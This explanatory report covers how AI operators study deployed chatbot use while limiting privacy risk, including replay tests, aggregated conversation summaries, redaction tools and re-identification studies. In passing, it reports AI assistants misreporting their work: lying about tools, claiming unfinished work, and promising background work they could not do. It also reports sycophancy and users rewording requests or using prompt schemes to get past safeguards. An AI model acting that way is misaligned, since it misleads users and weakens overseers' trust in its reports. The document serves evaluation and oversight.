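WildChat is much weaker on faults connected with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six faults they considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. This is difficult to reconcile with their average of 3.6 times for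 the eight misalignment faults, which include the same six, so the two numbers can't be on the same scale. The figure of 37 is therefore unreliable, but the weakness is probably real, because the difference between the groups was statistically significant on another measure.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

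The agreement is surprising because most WildChat conversations are mundane. It might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Another explanation Sheahan and Carroll consider is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failings such as errors and excessive compliance. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. An older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking, but it might share the bias.

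These results weaken an operator's case for storing ordinary chats for a long time. If predictions based on donated conversations from two or three years ago are within a factor of three on average, private logs mainly add precision. But OpenAI could establish this only by comparing the predictions with its own logs. And a health insurer can't use WildChat to learn how a new model will handle its policies. It could instead use conversations that customers volunteer for testing or realistic ones written by staff, though the staff-written ones would have some of the problems of artificial tests.

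### Replaying an agent's work

Logged prompts alone are not enough to replay an agent's work. An agent fixing a program may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the state of files and servers at that moment. If the new model acts on live systems, it can cause the damage that the test was meant to predict, but without realistic responses from its tools, it is no longer in the situation that was logged.

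Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, originally done by GPT-5.4 and now repeated by GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult four things:

- the original record of the task, including its tool results and errors
- the code as it was at the time, with files that the employee had not yet saved to the shared project
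- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- network services, in read-only form

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

The technique works, but it needs far more stored data than a chat replay. The insurer would need copies of its customers' policy records as they were at the time of each conversation, plus a database of earlier look-ups about other customers. Replaying one conversation would then involve the data of people who had nothing to do with it. OpenAI tested the technique on its own staff's work, and could include only tasks for which it had the complete code. An insurer could reduce the problem by using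 a test database with invented customers, but this would make the replay less realistic.

Even a perfect replay starts from what people asked an older model to do. When a new model can work independently for much longer, people give it tasks that aren't in any log. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of such a model revealed new failures that OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding safeguards. It also turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep detailed records of incidents, even if they delete most other text quickly.

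### Looking for faults through users' reactions

A replay ends with the new model's reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted, and some faults are visible only in that reaction. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The code didn't look wrong until the user ran it and wrote back, annoyed, that all their data was gone.

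Sheahan had language models search past conversations, again only from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood got worse. Without being told which faults to look for, the models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something to cause this, quoted the evidence, rated the severity from 0 to 7, and grouped similar cases to find patterns.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user had felt a strong earthquake, and the assistant repeatedly insisted, based on outdated sources, that it had been a different one somewhere else. In another, a user waited for hours because the assistant had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. In a third, a user told the assistant to stop after it had ended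 eight replies in a row with the same offer instead of taking the next step. Each of those replies would have seemed harmless to a grader that read only one response.

The method also caught some problems by luck. One user wanted help with an increasingly desperate message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been a romance scam. The models flagged the conversation because they mistook the distress in the draft for the user's own.

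Text alone was enough to recover known differences between models, such as GPT-5 seeming less warm than GPT-4o but making fewer untrue statements. The quality of the search depends heavily on which model reads the text. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better at finding real problems and judging their severity than the older o3, which was better at both than o1.

A doubling is a modest signal, though. Sheahan doesn't report how common violations were in either group, so readers can't tell how many flagged conversations contained no violation or how many violations happened while the user stayed cheerful. The search would also miss the false good news about IVF, which the insurer could catch only by comparing the answer with the policy.

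This kind of search also needs logs of whole conversations, with the messages in order and linked by a session identifier, so a random sample of single responses is useless for it. To find the faults, the models have to assess the emotional state of everyone whose conversation they process, including the many people whose bad mood had nothing to do with the assistant.

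## Studying deployed use through aggregated summaries

Sheahan used language models to read conversations and find unhappy users, but their output still quoted individual conversations. An operator can restrict the output further by showing its analysts only descriptions of large groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. OpenAI uses a simpler design to study ChatGPT, in which a model sorts messages into fixed categories and researchers see the totals.

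### How Anthropic Insights works

The tool starts with a random sample of conversations, sometimes a million or more, and processes it in six steps.

1. **Ask questions.** Claude reads each conversation and answers the same list of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. One might be "What task is the user working on?", answered in a sentence. Others have fixed options or a number as the answer, and ordinary software takes care of simple counts such as the number of messages. Claude has instructions to leave private details out of its answers.
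2. **Group similar answers.** Software converts each one-sentence answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar sentences get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The analyst chooses k, which can run to thousands.
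3. **Drop small groups.** A group survives only if it has a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of different accounts. Without the second condition, one person's hundred chats about the same lawsuit could form a group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on the tool, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum.
4. **Describe each group.** Claude reads a sample of the one-sentence answers, not the conversations, and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
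5. **Check for private information.** A model reads the descriptions, and the tool removes any group whose description gives private information away. The scale runs from 1, for details that could single out a person, to 5, for none at all. A 3, which might narrow the search to a few thousand people, is acceptable.
6. **Arrange the groups.** Claude sorts them under broader headings. The analyst sees each group's title, description and size, and how its conversations scored on the other questions.

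Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, almost all of it for the first step. That is about a twentieth of what the insurer pays to run the same number of sessions, so cost is unlikely to stop an operator from doing this every month.

### The IVF question, step by step

Anthropic left business customers out of its published results, so the insurer would have to build its own version. Suppose it runs that version on a month's 100,000 conversations. In one of them, the customer who asked about a second round of IVF also mentioned being 38, having had the first round in March at a clinic on Marlow Street, and not wanting a manager to find out. The assistant wrongly answered that the plan would pay.

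| After this step | What remains of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Before the first step | The full text, with the age, clinic, month and manager |
| Questions | Task: "find out whether a health plan covers another round of fertility treatment". Language: English. Customer's messages: 3 |
| Grouping | Membership of a group of 640 conversations with similar tasks |
| Minimum size | The same, because 640 is well above the minimum |
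| Description | "Check cover for fertility treatment. Customers ask which treatments their plan includes and what they would have to pay." |
| Privacy check | The same, with a rating of 5 |
| What the analyst sees | The title, the description, the number 640, and totals such as "91% in English" |

If the model follows its instructions, the first step removes the personal details, and the customer's conversation ends up as one of 640. The false answer is also lost, because the insurer asked only about the customer's task.

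### How far the descriptions match the conversations

Staff at Anthropic compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some requests. In a further check of 5,904 conversations that the tool had sorted into groups, an average of 3% did not clearly belong in their group.

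Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole process on 19,476 invented conversations about 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. The tool placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, for invented conversations about harmful subjects, possibly in part because Claude had been evasive when writing them.

To check privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% for the one-sentence summaries and to none for the group descriptions. The rater had scored 98% on a separate test set, but it is a language model checking text that a language model wrote. They acknowledge that a private detail might get through if several steps fail in the same way.

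### Three outside teams, 2026

Before 2026, researchers outside the AI companies could read the companies' own analyses or study public collections such as WildChat. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let three teams use the tool to study their own questions about Claude conversations. The teams came from Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

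According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each team's run covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, all from people on individual plans (Free, Pro and Max). METR studied the coding assistant Claude Code, and its sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic improve its models with their data. Outside researchers had no access to the conversations.

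The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the transcripts. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over weeks of runs on real data, but outsiders would have needed a new privacy review for each attempt, which made this impractical. WildChat was an imperfect substitute because it contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

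Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped phrase the questions, and its legal and privacy staff approved the final versions. After the runs, staff read every group description before passing on the results. The teams' drafts arrived about 60 days later. Staff checked them for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described the tool. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to accuracy, users' privacy, Anthropic's confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules.

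| Team | Product | Share of groups Anthropic redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only groups made from free-text answers. Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse but held back those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made the descriptions misleading. The table leaves out that question.

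The teams could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and anyone can now download the group data they worked from. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the runs and had the final say on which results to share. Researchers in the pilot were therefore independent in their questions and conclusions, but still had to trust the company for the data.

### What the teams found

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the tool to sort 249,834 conversations into tiers by how much was at stake. Their main finding is that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved work that affects other people, is hard to undo or could do serious damage.

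Anthropic's announcement describes this as "over half of Claude conversations", which is too high because it excludes the 34% of conversations in which the tool found no task to assess. The share of all conversations is about 37%. The tiers are also generous. A client email that needs careful wording counts as "consequential", the same tier as a budget forecast that decides a company's spending. Only about 8% of all conversations reached the top tier, for work such as regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability.

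Shao and colleagues also found that people led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. An unclear request, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding slowed the user down in 49.7% of conversations. In most of these cases, the user tried to fix the problem, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing material.

The accuracy of the labels is uncertain. For each question, the researchers compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100%. They used the same ten conversations to improve and test the instructions, so the 100% is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would score 100% about one time in eighteen.

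They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the options, using normalised entropy:

H ÷ log K

Here K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the answers. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75, so its answers varied, but random labels would have scored close to 1.

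When Anthropic announced the pilot's results, the other two teams had only early findings. Oxford found that Claude tended to be warmer with more positive users and to refuse or disagree with users who pushed back. The data can't show which caused which. Anthropic also warns that the accuracy figures it published in 2024 apply to questions about topics, and that its paper from that year did not validate the tool on questions about users' emotions.

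METR compared the time tasks took using Claude Code with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Newer models appeared to save considerably more time. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers, which is reassuring but doesn't show how large the savings are. If Claude always estimated twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect but the estimated speed-up would be double the true one. A comparison between two models could still be valid if the error were the same for both.

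### ChatGPT and fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of OpenAI's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The study analyzed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Six of the seven authors worked with OpenAI's research team, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard.

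They decided on the categories in advance and had GPT-5 models sort messages into them. The models labelled each message by topic, by whether it concerned work, and by what the user wanted, among other things. The researchers did not read users' messages. To study users' jobs and education, they used a "secure data clean room", an environment that lets analysts combine two sets of records but take only totals away. (The description comes from the paper's own text, as reposted by a Chinese site under the title *人们如何使用ChatGPT*.)

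Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%, for example when they wanted to reflect or play.

*What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University, points out that the study's sample leaves out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in. It also notes that automated classifiers make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations. The study is therefore good evidence about adults' personal accounts but weak evidence about a company's own chatbot.

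Unlike groups that an algorithm forms afresh in each run, fixed categories stay the same, so an operator can follow them over time. OpenAI has since turned the approach into a regular data series called Signals. Rijo (2026) uses its figures in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* to report that practical advice now comes first, with 28.1% of requests. Researchers can download the data released with OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which divide consumers' work-related use into 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. But fixed categories can't reveal a use that nobody thought of. The insurer would notice more questions about claims, but unless "appeals" was already on the list, it wouldn't notice that customers had started asking the assistant to write appeals against the insurer.

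The choice of categories also affects which use looks most common. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, divides 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations into 28 subjects. Health is the largest, with one conversation in ten. A health question might count as practical guidance or as seeking information in OpenAI's scheme, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Rutgers instead collected its data from 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share a year of conversations. Volunteers may not be typical users, and some may withhold their most private chats. But they know that researchers are studying them, and the researchers don't depend on OpenAI to run the analysis. The public also sees only totals from this study.

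### What the summaries leave out

A minimum group size excludes rare events first. If the minimum is 50, a use has to occur in at least 1 in 5,000 conversations to appear in a run of 250,000. OpenAI could find faults seven times rarer in its replay experiments, though it used nearly three times as many conversations. The limit is stricter in practice because k-means may split 80 similar conversations into two groups of 40, both below the minimum. Anthropic merges some groups that are too small instead of deleting them, but this can put unrelated activities under one description.

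The minimum also applies to combinations of answers. Suppose the insurer adds a question for the model: "Does the assistant's answer agree with the policy look-up?" This could catch the false answer about IVF. If 300 of the month's 100,000 conversations get a "no", the insurer learns that 0.3% of its answers contradict the policy. But if ten of those are among the 640 about fertility treatment, the tool suppresses that figure because ten is below the minimum, and the insurer wouldn't learn that the fault is five times as common there as elsewhere.

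Even when the fault is visible in a count, an engineer can't tell from the count how to repair it. The model may have misread "one cycle covered, used in March", or the server may have sent it the wrong customer's policy. To find out which, someone has to see the prompt, the look-up result and the answer together. An operator that keeps only summaries would have to switch on logging and wait for the fault to occur again.

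Another limit is that an operator learns only about what it asks. In the first run, the insurer asked about customers' tasks and learned nothing about wrong answers. If it thinks to ask about wrong answers a month later, after deleting the conversations, it can apply that question only to new ones. According to its *Economic Index June 2026 report*, Anthropic now samples some conversations every day, which lets it follow daily and hourly patterns. An operator could do the same and delete the text soon afterwards, but it would have to choose its questions well.

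Asking about faults directly creates a different problem. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is nothing to report. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask for a criticism of a conversation in which Claude behaved well, it will find one, however small. Researchers who asked "What did the assistant do wrong?" would therefore find a problem in every conversation. In an example from the company's guidance, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and decides that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations.

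The next steps can make such problems sound worse. When describing groups, Claude follows instructions to prefer clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, which helps Anthropic find real misuse but also produces false alarms. Legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers not to use these descriptions to measure how common a harm is. It recommends using fixed categories for the counts, and either offering a "nothing notable" option or first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

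Shao and colleagues mostly followed this approach. The tool looked for the source of a difficulty only in conversations where it had already found one, and it could answer "not applicable" to the stakes question. But it had to rate how far the user had broken the task into steps in every conversation, including the roughly 85,000 in which it had found no task. The researchers had also changed this scale from five points to six to stop the model from choosing 3 by default. Their averages for this question are probably less reliable than their figures on stakes.

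Group sizes also vary by chance, because two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a group grows from 600 to 700 conversations between two months, what customers want may have changed, or the algorithm may just have divided the conversations differently.

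### The version that leads back to accounts

When Anthropic uses the tool to enforce its rules, it omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Under the GDPR, these results would be personal data, even if the descriptions sound general.

Anthropic wants the link to individual accounts because some abuse is visible only across many accounts, and because it needs to know which ones to ban. Tamkin and colleagues report that the tool found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The tool groups conversations by meaning,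 so it found several such schemes that a filter for identical wording would have missed.

Anthropic also used the tool to check its automatic safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, it compared how often the classifiers flagged them with how concerning Claude rated them. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat statistics. They also missed translations of sexually explicit text.

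Only a few staff can see the results of the safety runs. If a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers can open flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically on the basis of a group alone. In 2024 Anthropic excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so the safety runs could not have found a scheme that used those accounts. The tool is also not good at finding a single case of extreme misuse, even without the minimum group size, because it still looks for similarities between conversations.

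The research and safety uses partly overlap. When a research run finds a group that breaks the rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The team can't identify anyone from the description but could use it to decide where to look next. Before the 2024 US elections, suspicious groups in the safety runs led Anthropic to do further runs, read some individual conversations and remove accounts.

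## Removing identities from logs: redaction, session identifiers and re-identification

Operators that store conversations for debugging can make them less revealing by masking names, addresses and account numbers in the text, and by labelling the records with codes that don't point to a customer. Neither step makes a conversation anonymous, and language models have made it easier to work out who wrote a text.

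### What people type

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of personal details on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address. It flagged more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already redacted the data with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for removing personal details. This figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the flagged details were names of people and organisations, and some of the people were fictional. But about half of all translation requests contained such details, presumably because people paste in whole letters and emails. Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic that detectors don't cover, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

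*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzes complete ChatGPT histories that volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated in February 2026. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs or education, 19% habits and 12% mood or personality. Only 2% contained personal identifiers, and another 1.9% account credentials. Redaction software therefore doesn't remove most of the personal information people reveal.

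Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found health information in about 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same collection. This count is broad, since it includes exercise routines and people who gave their age when asking about fitness. The more serious cases, such as stigmatised conditions or the name of a hospital, made up 3.6% of all conversations, and 632 conversations contained a medical record number or similar identifier. Software had replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders before the count. Either the software missed some of the hospitals and identifiers, or the model used for the count classified placeholders as real ones.

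### How Privacy Filter works

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details so that other software can mask them. The model card lists eight categories of these details (OpenAI, 2026). The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so an operator can redact its logs without sending the original text to another company. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own data.

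| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Person | Names and usernames of private individuals |
| Address | Places associated with a private individual |
| Email | Personal email addresses |
| Phone | Private individuals' phone numbers |
| URL | Web or IP addresses that identify someone or are meant for a private audience |
| Date | Birth dates and other dates that identify someone |
| Account number | Card, bank and other account numbers |
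| Secret | Passwords, access keys and other credentials |

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave a lot of detail in the log. In the insurer's IVF conversation, the customer's age, the treatment and the worry about a manager don't fit any of the filter's categories. The month of the first round and the clinic's address on Marlow Street might fit one if the model connects them with a private individual. OpenAI trained the model to focus on identifiers and often to preserve context that isn't strongly tied to a person. An operator that wants a different rule has to train the model further.

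Privacy Filter gives each token one of 33 labels. One label means "nothing personal". Each of the eight categories of personal detail has four more, which show whether the token is the first, a middle or the last token of a detail, or the whole detail.

The labels have to fit together, because a middle can't follow "nothing personal", for example. The model therefore chooses labels for the whole text jointly, by looking for the permitted sequence with the highest total score:

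total = start score + sum of the tokens' label scores + sum of the scores for each step from one label to the next + end score

Suppose the text contains "14 Marlow Street". To keep the arithmetic simple, only these labels are available and every permitted step scores zero. The scores are invented.

| Token | Score as part of an address | Score as "nothing personal" |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.0 (first) | 1.0 |
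| Marlow | 1.0 (middle) | 1.2 |
| Street | 2.0 (last) | 0.5 |

The model masks all three words of "14 Marlow Street" because masking the whole address scores 5.0 and masking none of it scores 2.7. Choosing the best label for each token separately would mask "14" and "Street" but leave "Marlow", a sequence that isn't permitted. A text of 100 tokens has 33^100 possible label sequences, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm instead moves through the text and keeps only the best sequence that ends in each label, which takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per token.

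Operators can adjust six of the step settings. If they increase the penalty for staying on "nothing personal", the filter misses fewer personal details but masks more harmless text. The extra masking is probably worthwhile for logs that many people can search, but it may remove the evidence an engineer needs to find out why the assistant misread a date.

### What Privacy Filter misses

Redaction tests mostly report recall, the share of personal details that the software finds, and precision, the share of its redactions that are correct. On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial texts, OpenAI measured 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision. Correcting mistakes in the test's labels raised precision to 96.8% and recall only to 98.1%. The correction was unlikely to lower the score because it covered only cases in which the filter had found something missing from the labels.

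The results were much worse on a set of short English sentences that OpenAI wrote to test how much the model relies on clues such as "my home number is". The table shows recall for some of the categories.

| Detail | Clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
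| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

This matters for chatbots because the clue is often in the assistant's question. If the insurer's assistant asks for a phone number and the customer types only the digits, software that filters each message separately processes the digits without the question. The insurer should filter the whole conversation together, which Privacy Filter allows for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

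The model may still miss an identifier if the clue to its meaning is far away in the text. In another test, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few such cases. Each layer of the model also attends to only 128 tokens on either side of a given token, which may contribute to the drop.

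Unusual spelling causes further misses. Recall was 63% when spaces broke up a personal detail and 67% when the writer spelled out digits as words, but 98% for email addresses written with "at" and "dot". Line breaks inside a detail lowered precision to 45%, partly because the model labeled pieces of web addresses as names.

Recall was between 94% and 97% in the six European languages of PII-Masking-300k. OpenAI also tested 13 other languages with artificial texts, and recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. When a clue preceded the personal detail, recall was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in 11 other languages. Elsewhere, the model card reports 86% for an English test of the same design and size and does not explain the difference, so the gap between languages is more informative than the exact figures.

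### Independent comparisons

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) compared the model with Presidio, the open model GLiNER and the general-purpose model GPT-4o. The scores below are F1 scores on English texts. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

| Test data | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
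| Financial | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| Medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| Legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all five sets, but GPT-4o was far better on medical questions, which most resemble the insurer's logs. Most of Privacy Filter's low scores come from masking too much. On customer-support messages, it found 84% of the details, but fewer than half of its redactions matched the labels. Uppala's strict scoring counts a redaction only if it starts and ends at exactly the right character. On financial texts, by contrast, the filter missed half of the details.

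Uppala also reports scores close to zero for Ukrainian and Persian, but the tests used general texts with labelled names, not private messages. Many of the names may belong to public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is meant to leave unredacted. These scores don't contradict OpenAI's figures for Russian and Arabic.

People disagree about what to mask, so no software can satisfy everyone. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants redacted parts of documents. They masked 89% of the details that the researchers considered always sensitive, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some participants masked nearly all of these contextual details and others almost none. On the full set of 200 documents, Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, and the best large models, which used tools to edit the documents, averaged 0.71.

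### Whether a reader can still recognise the person

Recall weights every detail equally. A tool that masks a customer's gender but leaves the birth date scores the same as one that does the opposite, although the birth date is much more revealing. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether a language model could still identify the person after redaction. They generated texts about invented people with realistic combinations of characteristics, redacted them with a range of tools, and asked the model to recover what it could. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. The model re-identified the person in 44% of cases when the identifiers appeared in their usual form and in 69% when they didn't.

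*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers, and included Privacy Filter. Each percentage below is the share of 100 invented people whom the model could re-identify.

| Redaction | English, usual form | English, unusual form | Malay, usual form | Malay, unusual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
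| None | 100% | 91% | 100% | 96% |
| Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 42% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a redaction prompt | 21% | 24% | 20% | 37% |

Privacy Filter works about as well as the larger model on tidy English text but much worse on anything else. The comparison may favour Claude Haiku somewhat, because another Claude model wrote the texts and carried out the attack. The people in the test were unusually easy to identify, since Chew and colleagues chose records that already stood out. Using a large model for redaction costs more, and if another company runs it, that company receives the original conversation.

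### The chance that one identifier survives

Even a high recall leaves many conversations with something in them. If the software finds each identifier with probability r, and its misses are independent of one another, it finds all n identifiers in a conversation with probability r^n. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − r^n

| Recall | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|
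| 99% | 9.6% |
| 98% | 18.3% |
| 95% | 40.1% |
| 90% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 89.3% |

If 5,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly conversations contain ten identifiers each, redaction with 98% recall would still leave at least one identifier in about 915 of them.

Misses are not independent. If a customer's unusual surname appears ten times, the software will tend to catch every copy or miss every copy. If it always did one or the other, the chance of any copy surviving would be only 2%, but all ten would survive together. However the misses are related, the chance that at least one identifier survives at 98% recall is between 2% and 20%, the sum of the ten separate chances. The more important uncertainty is whether 98% applies to the insurer's customers at all, given how far recall fell on phone numbers and addresses without clues.

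The 98% is also measured per token, not per identifier. If errors on each token were independent, a five-token address would be fully masked only 90% of the time (0.98^5 = 0.904). Joint decoding makes the labels within an address depend on one another, so the true figure is probably higher. A partly masked address may still identify someone, depending on which part remains.

OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool, and recommends human review and local testing for medical, legal and financial text. The filter is still worth using before storing logs, because someone who searches a redacted log for a neighbour's name is much less likely to find it, and a thief can't use phone numbers that the filter has removed.

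### What a session identifier adds

Redaction changes the text of a record, but the operator also attaches identifiers to each record, and these determine which records a reader can link. A session identifier links the messages in a session, which allows several uses that separate messages don't.

- Engineers can find faults that develop over several turns, such as an assistant that contradicts its earlier answer or forgets that the customer has already given a policy number.
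- They can recognise repeated attempts, whether by a customer who isn't getting an answer or by someone rewording a forbidden request until the model complies.
- Analysts can sample conversations instead of messages. If 90 conversations have two messages each and ten have 50, the ten long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 74% of the messages. A random sample of messages would mostly describe them.
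- When a customer asks for deletion, the operator can find every call that belongs to the conversation.

Sampling by person requires an identifier that persists across conversations. When Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled one WildChat conversation per IP address, requests for explanations were the most common task. Without that limit, story writing was the most common, because a few people had asked for a great many stories.

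The longer an identifier lasts, the more of a user's prompts it links. In the histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, a session identifier would link the prompts in one conversation, about six on average, whereas a permanent user identifier would link all 427 prompts that the median user had written in 75 conversations.

### How linked messages narrow the search

Suppose the insurer has two million customers. One of them mentions being 38 in one message, names a town in another and mentions working as a vet in a third. If one customer in 60 is 38, one in 400 lives in that town and one in 1,000 is a vet, the separate messages fit about 33,000, 5,000 and 2,000 people. If the three facts are independent, the number of customers expected to fit all of them is

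2,000,000 × 1/60 × 1/400 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.08

If anyone fits the details in these messages, it is probably only one person, even though none of the messages contains a name or any other obvious identifier. In early work on re-identification, Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how linking a person's posts affects re-identification. They split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller film forums, and tried to match the profiles using only what people had written about films. At a precision of 90%, they matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

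A language model can infer some personal characteristics from very little text linked to the same user. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a model guess each user's country, gender and age from the remaining messages. For most users whose country or gender the model eventually got right, it had settled on the correct answer within about the first 5% of their history. Age took far more text, with a median of 70%.

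| Characteristic | F1 of the model | F1 of always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

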